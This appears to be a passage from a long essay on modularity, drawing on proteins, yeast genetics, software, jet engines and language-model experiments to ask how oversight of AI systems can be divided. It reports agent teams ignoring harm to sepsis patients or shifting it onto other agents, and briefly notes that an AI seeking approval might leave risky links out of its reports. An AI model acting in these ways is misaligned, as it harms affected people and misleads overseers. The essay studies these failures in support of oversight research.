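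The choice of scale matters even more. A protein can't bind less than not at all, and instruments have limits of their own, so measurements bunch up at a floor and a ceiling. Park and colleagues therefore add up the effects of a variant's amino acids into a score s, and pass the score through an S-shaped curve:

y = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−s))

Here y is the measured function, and L and U are its lowest and highest measurable values. Without the curve, main effects explain a median of only 59% of the variance, and main effects plus pairwise interactions explain 87%. In one dataset on an antibody's binding to influenza B, 99.9% of the 65,536 variants measure at L. In that dataset, main effects explain 1% of the variance without the curve and 97% with it.

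Dupic and colleagues read that floor as strong high-order interaction, since several mutations that do nothing alone may together make binding possible. Both readings fit, because requiring ten things at once is the same as counting how many are present and applying a cut-off at ten. The curve moves the coupling out of the parts and into the rule for recombining them, which helps anyone who knows the rule. But it can also absorb interactions that deserve attention. When Dupic and colleagues simulated a protein with four pairwise interactions and no floor or ceiling, an additive model left a bend in the data that looked like a measurement limit. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, a 2025 antibody study, acknowledges that nobody can tell in advance which description will suit a given system, and tries both.

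They also object to measuring importance by variance. In another of their simulations, three-way effects had the same total size as the main effects but barely raised the variance explained. Such effects can still determine which mutations a protein can accumulate one at a time without losing its function, much as in the NK model.

Later results differ by system and by property. In 2025 the Wellcome Sanger Institute described tests of hundreds of thousands of variants of one small protein, FYN-SH3. The protein kept its shape and function across thousands of combinations, and only a few amino acids in its core were critical to its structure. *Biophysical trade-offs in antibody evolution are resolved by conformation-mediated epistasis* (2026) measured five properties of the same set of antibodies. Interactions explained 9%, 10% and 22% of the variation in binding to three coronavirus strains,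 but 57% of the variation in how much antibody the cells produced, although this property varied little and the model fitted it less well. Outside proteins, interactions can be nearly as large as the effects of mutations. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* (2026) covers nearly all 262,144 versions of a nine-letter stretch of genetic code that controls how much protein a gene yields. The typical interaction was 0.21 and the typical effect of a mutation was 0.26, even though the method filled in missing sequences with as little interaction as possible.

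Park and colleagues acknowledge that most positions in each protein stayed fixed, which probably kept its overall fold intact, and that interactions that determine the fold might only appear in a much larger experiment. Even when a few effects account for most of the variance, they can be hard to find. In the influenza B dataset, ten main effects account for 90% of the variance, but identifying them from a random sample takes more than 16,000 variants because nearly all variants show no binding. In another antibody dataset of the same size, where almost no variants are at the floor or ceiling, 99 variants are enough.

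### Double mutants in yeast

Genes can interact much as amino acids do. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* defines a genetic interaction as the difference between the effect of disturbing two genes together and the effect predicted from disturbing each one separately. More than 80% of the genes in baker's yeast are non-essential, meaning that the cell survives the loss of any one of them. One reason is that some genes back each other up, so losing one does little harm but losing both can be fatal.

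The prediction again depends on the scale. Suppose losing one gene cuts growth to 80% of normal and losing another cuts it to 50%. Multiplying the effects predicts 40% for the double mutant, and adding the losses predicts 30%. If the double mutant grows at 35%, the interaction is negative (worse than expected) under the first rule and positive under the second.

The laboratories of Brenda Andrews, Charles Boone and Chad Myers combined mutations in nearly all yeast genes, two at a time, and published the full map of genetic interactions in 2016 (Costanzo and colleagues). The map is based on about 23 million gene pairs, according to *mSphere of Influence*, a commentary on that work. *Humanized yeast genetic interaction mapping predicts synthetic lethal interactions of FBXW7* puts the number of negative interactions at about 550,000, which is about 2.4% of the pairs. This count excludes positive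 interactions, where the double mutant does better than expected.

Even with a share of 2.4%, coupling can be substantial. Yeast has only about 6,000 genes, so if every negative interaction joined a different pair, the average gene would have more than 180 partners. The map is intelligible because a gene's partners line up with its function in the cell instead of being scattered at random, and researchers have used lists of these partners to work out what poorly understood genes do. When the FBXW7 researchers kept only strong negative interactions between genes with a human counterpart, they found dense clusters around DNA repair and the cell cycle, and around the machinery that makes proteins.

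Essential genes are the exception to this pattern. They are hubs with unusually many interactions, so dividing the cell by function would cut many of their links. The map also covers only pairs of genes, so it can't reveal a failure that requires three simultaneous mutations.

### When selection produces modules

Simon argued that systems built from stable pieces have time to evolve. Simulations suggest that selection alone often fails to produce such pieces, even when the problem allows them.

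In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved networks such as logic circuits by repeatedly copying the best performers with random changes. One goal for a circuit with four inputs was to compute (X xor Y) AND (Z xor W), where xor is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. This task is nearly decomposable by construction. The effect of X depends entirely on Y, and likewise for Z and W, but each pair affects the output only through a single bit. Yet when the goal stayed constant, evolution typically produced highly optimised circuits with no modular structure.

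They then switched the goal every 20 generations between this one and a version with "or" in the middle instead of "and". Both goals need the same two exclusive-or calculations and differ only in how to combine them. Modular circuits now appeared. Kashtan and Alon suggest that the switching drives the population towards a region where good solutions to both goals lie close together, so that a few changes can turn one into the other. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) uses a mathematical version to address another finding, that varying goals in this way can speed up evolution considerably.

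*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested a different cause of modularity, selection for few connections. The networks were evolved to detect whether certain patterns were present in both the left and right halves of a small image. Networks selected only for performance remained largely non-modular, while those also selected for few connections became modular, even when the goal stayed the same, and adapted faster to new tasks. A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that without selection for few connections, networks did not evolve a hierarchy even when the task had one.

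The two accounts predict that modularity will be missing under different conditions. Kashtan and Alon's account predicts that it should be missing where the goal never changes, or where each new goal shares no subproblems with the last. Clune and colleagues' account predicts that it should be missing where selection does not penalize connections. Both causes can operate at once. Both sets of experiments used tasks that people had assembled from separable pieces, so they show when selection will find a division that exists in the task, but give no reason to expect modularity when the task has no such division.

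Neither account gives a firm prediction of whether language models are modular. Their training text contains an enormous variety of tasks with shared subproblems, which should favour modules. But the connections within a layer already exist and using them carries almost no penalty, which should not favour modules.

### Neurons with one main job

A neuron in a neural network combines many input numbers into one output number. Researchers long thought that individual neurons were nearly useless for understanding what happens inside a network, because many responded to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed concepts.

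Several results from 2026 have revived the case for analyzing models neuron by neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features from sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, warns that the figure depends on thresholds and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". These can look unrelated until someone traces how the neuron developed.

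In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, which is to add the name "John".

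A neuron with one main job can still be strongly coupled to others. Each dial on Simon's silent safe has one clear job, but the safe opens only when all ten are set correctly. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before a model gave a wrong answer about a fact. Most of those neurons stood for something connected with the fact, so a person can still interpret them. But someone who switched them off one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered, as might happen with a pair of yeast genes that back each other up. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish a neuron's different roles by its interactions with other components, so identifying its current role requires examining those interactions too.

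Tigges and colleagues also report that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compares 23 models using the same 2.9% limit on added error. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which form about 41 billion pairs. Even if every neuron has a label, most of the work of explaining a large model may lie in explaining how neurons combine.

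### From biological measurements to judgments

Anyone who divides a judgment into parts makes the same two choices as the protein researchers. Suppose an AI system has two safeguards, either of which would prevent the same accident. A reviewer who removes one safeguard at a time from the deployed system will find that neither makes a difference, while a reviewer who adds one at a time to a system with no safeguards will find that each prevents the accident. Park and colleagues suggest testing single and double mutations from several very different working proteins to learn how the rest of protein space behaves. The equivalent for a safety review would be to change two things at a time, from more than one starting system.

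The scale on which reviewers report matters for the same reason. If they report only a pass or a fail for each part of a review, a narrow pass looks the same as a comfortable one. When a system narrowly passes two parts and then fails because of both weaknesses, the failure will look like an interaction between them. With scores, reviewers could see that the weaknesses simply added up.

The low error rates for proteins are harder to apply to AI systems. In Park and colleagues' datasets, at most 2% of variants departed from the pairwise model's prediction by more than a fifth of the measured range. Biologists can tolerate that error because fitting a model to proteins doesn't change them. But training changes an AI system in response to its review, so the rare combinations that the review misjudges may become more common, as with the paired faults in the previous section.

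## Software, jet engines and the teams that build them

Engineers choose how to divide a product into parts, whereas researchers studying evolved or trained systems have to discover the parts. Engineers usually give each part to a separate team. If the division works badly, they can change it or employ people to manage the interactions between parts. Redesigns have removed some of the coupling between parts, but some of it appears to follow from physics.

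### A browser before and after its redesign

Linux was developed as open-source software, while Mozilla began as a proprietary web browser whose code later became public. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* found that Linux was more modular than the first version of Mozilla. Mozilla's developers then redesigned the browser to make it more modular, and the new version was more modular than even Linux. It was still a web browser, so much of the earlier coupling must have come from how people had written the program, not from what a browser has to do.

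Other programs provide similar evidence. Many have a core, a set of files that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly. Baldwin and colleagues found that the size of the core varies widely, even among programs that do the same job. This is mildly encouraging for an overseer, because if reviewers can't divide a piece of AI-written work, the cause may be how the AI organised it, and another version might be easier to check.

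But coupling can return. Almossawi (2013), in *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?*, measured 23 releases of Firefox, Mozilla's later browser. Its propagation cost, the average share of files that a change to one file could affect directly or indirectly, rose from 4% in version 1.0 to 24% in version 5.0 and then levelled off. In an average release, a change to one file could affect about ten files directly and about 2,300 indirectly, out of some 13,000. Over the whole series, the code inside individual files became slightly simpler, so a reviewer who read the files one at a time would have seen gradual improvement and missed the increase in coupling.

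The sixfold rise probably overstates the damage, because a single link that closes a loop can raise propagation cost sharply. Almossawi considered the later level reasonable and did not establish what had caused the increase. Still, a program can become more tightly coupled without anyone deciding to make it so, and developers who want a design to stay divisible have to keep measuring its coupling.

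### Machines that carry power

DARPA, the US military's research agency, once funded Daniel Whitney, an engineer at MIT, to study the design of complex mechanical products. The sponsors urged Whitney's group to copy computer chip makers. Chip makers' methods were attractive because about 300 people could design a microprocessor with three million parts in three years, whereas an airliner with as many parts might take 5,000 people five years. In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Whitney (2005) explains why the advice would not work.

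Part of the explanation is that a chip uses electricity to carry information, while a jet engine exists to deliver power. In a chip, only the logical meaning of a signal matters. If a circuit reads anything below 0.5 volts as 0 and anything from 4.5 to 5 volts as 1, small disturbances don't affect the result. Designers can also correct a wrong bit. A jet engine's side effects, such as vibration and heat, can be as powerful as its main function, and designers can't design the engine to ignore them. The rotor has to be balanced to within one part in 10,000, or it will explode.

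Power also makes connected parts change each other's behaviour, which Whitney calls back-loading. A simple circuit shows how. If a source with internal resistance R_s drives a part with resistance R_p, the share of the source's voltage that reaches the part is

R_p / (R_s + R_p)

Chip designers make the two resistances differ by a factor of a million or more. With R_p a million times R_s, the part receives 99.9999% of the voltage, and connecting nine more parts like it side by side only lowers this to 99.999%, so the source behaves almost the same whatever is attached to it. But a source transfers the most power when the two resistances are equal. The part then receives half the voltage, and connecting a second one like it cuts that to a third. Mechanical designers face the same choice between isolation and power. Whitney writes that isolating a turbine from its propeller as thoroughly as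 chip designers isolate their circuits would require a turbine the size of a house and a propeller the size of a small cooling fan.

A chip designer can therefore test an element once, put it in a library and use it in any number of designs. But makers of car transmissions always test them under load, because a transmission behaves differently once it is connected to something. Mechanical parts also do several jobs at once. The outer case of an automatic transmission holds in the fluid, keeps the gears in position, reduces noise and carries part of the driving force. Giving each job to a separate part would make the car too heavy.

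Whitney had made the argument several years earlier, and chips have since provided a partial test of it. From about 1978 to 1990, designers could assemble chips from library elements with little knowledge of the underlying physics. As chips became denser and faster, they gave off enough heat to destroy themselves unless something removed it. Heat travels between parts that have no designed connection, so designers had to consider the whole chip again. This is good evidence for Whitney's account, because power increased while the type of product stayed the same. But the test is not clean, because designers also gave up the library elements to save space.

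Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005), in *Tradeoff between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, point to weight, tight packaging and power consumption as constraints that can rule out a fully modular design. Some of these constraints are negotiable, since a customer who accepts a heavier and bulkier machine can have a more modular one. But a turbine will affect the shaft it turns however much weight or space the design allows. This is the strongest argument that redesign cannot remove all coupling.

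Whitney's argument doesn't rule out dividing a judgment into parts, because a judgment consists of information. But the argument does apply to inferences from a part to the whole. A chip element that works on the test bench will work in the finished chip as long as designers follow the rules, but a transmission that works on the bench without a load may not work in a car. An overseer who examines the components of an AI system separately needs to know whether they are more like the chip element or the transmission.

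### What the jet-engine teams did not discuss

According to the mirroring hypothesis, a product's structure tends to copy that of the organisation that develops it. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin set out to test this in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, using programs that do the same job but come from different kinds of organisation. Baldwin and colleagues found smaller cores in open projects with scattered contributors, which fits the hypothesis.

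The influence could run in either direction. People who rarely meet may write loosely coupled code because they can't coordinate anything else. But a tightly coupled program may fail to attract outside contributors. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* warns that companies releasing proprietary code are likely to be disappointed unless its design makes it easy for outsiders to take part. If tight coupling does keep contributors away, the open projects that survive would be modular regardless of how their organisation affected the code.

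Mirroring gives managers a convenient rule that teams need to talk to each other when their parts affect each other. Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, checked how far teams followed this rule during the design of the PW4098, an airliner engine made by Pratt & Whitney. The engine had 54 components, grouped into eight systems, and each component had its own design team. Experts identified 569 interfaces where one component depended on another, for example because it had to fit around the other or withstand its heat. A survey of the teams found 423 cases in which one team had gone to another for technical information.

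| | Strong interface | Weak interface | No known interface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams talked | 180 | 169 | 74 |
| Teams did not talk | 70 | 150 | 2,219 |

In 90% of the possible pairings of components, the design matched the teams' conversations, mostly because the two components had no interface and their teams had no reason to talk. Of the 569 interfaces, 220 (39%) had no matching conversation. Conversations were missing for 28% of strong interfaces and 47% of weak ones. Of the 423 conversations, 74 (17%) were between teams whose components had no known interface.

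Many of the 220 missing conversations were probably harmless. The engine was a new version of an older one, and some interfaces concerned dimensions that were not supposed to change. Teams working on the same system also got a lot of information through a third team. When teams worked on different systems, 52% of interfaces had no matching conversation. Sosa and colleagues found no clear sign that these teams gave strong interfaces more attention than weak ones. In later interviews, engineers said they had mistaken many of the strong interfaces for weak ones.

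Two of these omissions led to major setbacks. In one, unexpected loads damaged hardware during early tests, and the company had to redesign components and rebuild its test engines. In the other, excessive loads shortened the life of a critical component, but nobody noticed until the first engines were in service, when the problem cost far more to fix. Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent such problems with a requirements document that teams updated regularly, partly to get teams on different systems to talk to each other. In two cases, teams met the requirements as written and saw no need to talk, so they never found out about loads between their components that were missing from the document.

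Both setbacks arose between modular systems, meaning those with most of their outside links to a few neighbouring systems. Sosa and colleagues suggest that modularity itself may make it harder for teams to handle the links that remain. This seems plausible, because a team that rarely needs anything from another system has few chances to hear about changes there. A division that is right about nearly every pair of parts can leave teams badly prepared for the exceptions because they are so rare.

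The conversations without a known interface were mostly a good sign. Twenty-five of them took place between modular systems, and many concerned real dependencies that the experts had missed. Some teams had looked for problems they remembered from earlier engines. A reviewer who sees only one subtask and doesn't know who has the others cannot look for problems this way.

The study covers one engine at one company and relies on team members' reports of their own conversations, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the manufacturer was experienced, the product was of a familiar kind, and the teams had an official list of requirements and could call a meeting. Reviewers working separately on a new kind of AI system would have none of these advantages.

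### The job of a system integrator

Pratt & Whitney had six more teams, the system integrators, who were responsible for making sure the engine worked as a whole rather than for any component. One team, for example, dealt with the dynamics of the rotating parts, which depend on components from several systems. The integrators made up a tenth of the 60 teams but took part in 257 of the 680 technical interactions in the programme, or 38%.

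Sosa and colleagues left the integrators out of their comparison because integrators talked to almost everyone. An integrator may therefore have been watching some of the 220 interfaces whose teams didn't talk directly, but the integrators didn't catch the two costly ones. For the next engine, managers created dedicated teams to follow particular problems across systems, such as the loads that spread through an engine when a fan blade breaks off. They knew to do this from what had gone wrong and from the study, which identified the missing conversations.

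Integrators let the other teams work as if the parts were less coupled than they are, which helps a lot when the product is too complicated for every team to follow. But the company then needs some people who understand the interactions among many parts. The person who recombines the answers in factored oversight has a similar job, though most proposals give that person only summaries to work from.

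### AI agents that leave safety to the team

Teams of AI agents now write software in much the same way, with a manager that divides the work among specialists. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a team behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

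No program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them and treating nobody else would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money. In each team, a manager agent split the program into eight modules for eight coding agents, which could not message each other.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for the other two models, so it did not consistently grow with capability. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing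 a model alone therefore poorly predicts how a team of copies will behave, much as testing a transmission without a load poorly predicts how it will behave in a car.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. The model recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. When they did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's responsibility. The table gives the estimated gain over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points. The last column gives the gain that remains after allowing for differences in testing, noticing and fixing.

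| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain after allowing for the three behaviours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, was responsible for the safety of the whole program, and could change any file. The manager wrote the safety document, which set out what the whole program had to achieve, before dividing the work. Teams reliably returned to the single agent's level only when they had both the lead and the document. The lead alone worked well with three of the five models, and the document alone helped modestly and inconsistently. The document had almost no effect on how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, but it seems to have made them more cautious within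 their own modules.

Several reasonable measures did not reliably help. The gain from group chat could not be distinguished from chance. Having agents review each other's modules did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for that safety did not close it either. Making one agent responsible worked better than making all of them responsible. There is a similar, familiar finding about people who witness an emergency in a crowd.

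The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The comparison is statistical, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every observation with a quotation. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. The lead and document together still helped on that task, but Opus 4.6 teams remained eight points behind the single agent. A third set of tests, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, gave similar results for the older Opus 4.1, with an independent ethics lead in place of the safety lead. All the models came from one developer.

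In the sepsis teams, the influence between modules fitted easily into a short message, but no agent had the job of finding out what that message should be. Anyone who ran the finished program on the training data could see that it was missing patients, and could have told the others in one sentence. Dividing an evaluation among several judges could create the same gap, though these agents were building a system rather than judging one.

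### Redesign, integrate or keep the judgment whole

An overseer who cannot divide a judgment into separate parts can ask for work that is easier to divide. An AI that writes a research report could state at every step which data it left out and which earlier results it relies on, so that reviewers of separate steps can see what connects them. This is equivalent to Mozilla's redesign, and it is attractive because the AI does most of the extra work. It has the same weakness as Pratt & Whitney's requirements document, because reviewers will check the connections that the report lists, and the dangerous one may not be listed. An AI trying to get a favourable verdict would also have a reason to leave it out.

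An integrator covers some of what the list omits, provided it has authority over the whole and some way to test it. The safety lead in the sepsis task had that authority and could test the program on patients whose diagnoses were known. A person combining reviews of a research project usually has no such test and must rely on understanding the work. If the project is too large for any person to understand, the integrator will have to be an AI, and the overseer will need a reason to trust its judgment.

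When one judge can take in all the material, it is often best not to divide the judgment. The single agent in the sepsis task had no colleagues to leave the problem to, and it did better than the ordinary team. For larger systems, an overseer can sometimes test the whole without understanding it, as engine makers do when they run a complete engine on a test stand. Such a test can catch interactions that nobody predicted, but only if they occur during the test. Pratt & Whitney ran its engines before selling them, and one of the two costly faults still appeared only in service.

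## Dividing reading and reasoning among workers who see only a part

Factored oversight is meant for material that no single judge can take in, so it divides the reading and thinking among many workers who each handle a fragment. Researchers have tested how well this works since 2018, with both people and language models. The results range from a system that completed more than a million consecutive steps without a mistake to groups of programmers who spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

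### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. When language models had to write out the whole solution in one go, they usually managed five or six disks, and their success rate fell to zero with more disks. Even a model that gets 99% of moves right will average only about 100 moves before its first error.

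Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk puzzle perfectly. MAKER makes separate calls to a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call receives a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), then the winning answer is right with probability

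1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being right (p = 0.99), raising the required lead by one vote makes errors about 99 times rarer. Requiring a lead of three votes then gives a 34% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was closer to one in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. To bring them closer to independence, MAKER discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. A few moves were still unusually hard, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

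The puzzle suits this method well. Each move depends on all the earlier ones, so the coupling is strong, but a list of disk positions contains everything the next worker needs to know. Identical answers are easy to count, and the workers' moves only have to be listed in order to recombine them. The instructions also gave the workers the strategy, so they didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues describe this as a test of execution rather than insight, and they leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way.

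### Moves that every copy gets wrong

A second puzzle shows that a small interface is not enough. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two blocks of n coloured pieces along a row by sliding and jumping them. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. As in the Towers of Hanoi, a worker needs only the current position to choose the next move. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave language models the strategy and asked for one move per call. The table gives the share of puzzles that OpenAI's o4-mini solved.

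| Pieces per side | Separate moves | Separate moves with voting | LEAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The model almost never made a mistake on most moves, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of choosing the right move to 23%, and requiring a ten-vote lead reduces it to 2%. After a wrong move, the next worker starts from the wrong position and has no history that would help it notice the error.

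LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's alternative, still accepts a move when all the isolated answers agree. When they disagree, it has the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, then takes a vote among the results. Planning ahead made o4-mini slightly worse on easy moves but better on hard ones, because a wrong move often leads to an obvious contradiction a few moves later. So the workers needed to see somewhat more than the logically sufficient minimum.

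Different models had trouble with mostly different moves. Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining several models but did not test this. An overseer who asks 100 copies of one model to judge a subtask may get the same mistake from all of them, and their agreement will look like strong evidence.

### Summarizing books and splitting questions

In both puzzles, a short message could carry everything the next worker needed, but novels are harder to pass on this way. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. Human supervisors judged one step at a time, so they could train the model without reading the books.

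Other people read 40 recent books in full and rated the summaries out of seven. The best model scored six, about the average for a human-written summary, on around 5% of the books, and five on around 15%. Most summaries included many of the important events, but they often read like a list rather than an account of the story. Wu and colleagues suggested that dividing the books might be partly responsible. In a mystery novel, a detail in the second chapter may not matter until the last, and whoever summarizes the second chapter has no reason to keep it.

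Language models can now read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need this procedure for ordinary books. It is still one of the better demonstrations that people can supervise work on a text they haven't read, and it also shows what they will miss.

Another early experiment divided reasoning to make it easier to trust. A model that explains its answer step by step may have reached that answer for other reasons, so a person who checks the explanation learns little. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic had a model split a question into subquestions, answer each in a separate context without the original question, and then combine the answers. To measure faithfulness, they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. They also checked whether hints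 towards a wrong answer swayed the model without appearing in its reasoning.

Answering subquestions in isolation made the reasoning considerably more faithful than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, probably because a worker who can't see the original question can't shape its answer to suit a particular conclusion. But the method kept only part of the accuracy gained from step-by-step reasoning. Developers have since improved accuracy mainly by training models to reason at length in a single context instead of dividing the work. Some loss of accuracy may still be worth accepting for an overseer if the steps that people check actually produced the answer.

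### When teams of agents beat a single agent

More recent experiments let AI agents use tools and decide for themselves how to proceed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same total budget for each and testing nine models on most of the tasks. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and a final step joined their results. In the others, an agent in charge coordinated the work, the members discussed it among themselves, or both. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score, averaged over models.

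| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (research on companies) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information online) | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

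The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%, so the task mattered far more than whether there was a team. In the finance tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the agent in charge could combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks were about as complex by Kim and colleagues' measure, but each action changed which actions were possible next.

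The losses on PlanCraft probably overstate how harmful it is to split a sequential task, because they partly reflect pointless divisions. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and made the object in three turns. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory. Their messages used up a budget that the single agent could spend on the task. A team with a larger budget might have lost less, and an overseer might well be willing to provide one.

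Kim and colleagues also found that using a team of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a benchmark. Similarly, when Yu and colleagues replaced an agent's full record with short messages, the strongest model gained least. As models improve, they will pass that level on more tasks, which weakens the case for splitting work merely to get it done, but not the case for splitting it so that someone can check it.

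Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams of independent agents and 4.4 in teams with an agent in charge, but they estimated those factors from the extra text that agents produced when coordination failed. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents. In their statistical model, which explains 37% of the variation in scores for configurations it was not fitted to, the differences come mostly from efficiency and not from the spread of errors.

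Some of a team's benefit may come from specialized instructions rather than separate workers. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can nearly match a team's performance at a much lower cost. The agent gets worse at choosing skills once the library is too large, mainly because it confuses similar ones.

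### Ought's relays and film reviews

The research organization Ought tested the idea on people, in conditions much closer to those of factored oversight. In autumn 2018, it asked 103 volunteer programmers to work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a program. Each programmer had ten minutes with the notes and code so far, then passed them to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The programmers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours in total and solved four. One person working alone would have taken 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and so could have solved at least 32 in the same time.

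The comparison is rough, because Ought ran no control group and the players had little practice working this way. Only 25 of the problems had more than five players, so some relays may have stopped too soon. But the longest relay had 41 players and still ended with one faulty line of code uncorrected. Finding the fault required understanding both the problem and the program, which took more than ten minutes. One player later recalled documents that took the full ten minutes to read. That player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

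By October 2019, Ought had switched from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of experts' work, which is closer to what an overseer of AI would do (Ought, 2019). *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reported the main results. It tested whether judges who had not read a film review could recognize false claims about it.

An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether it was true or false, from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, such as a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely that step was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

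| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations, as one step | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The divided evaluation did better than rejecting every claim, which would have been right 51% of the time. But Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the data, and with other pass marks the accuracy in the last row fell as low as 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. The experiment was also too small to determine whether dividing arguments further, into subclaims, improved the results.

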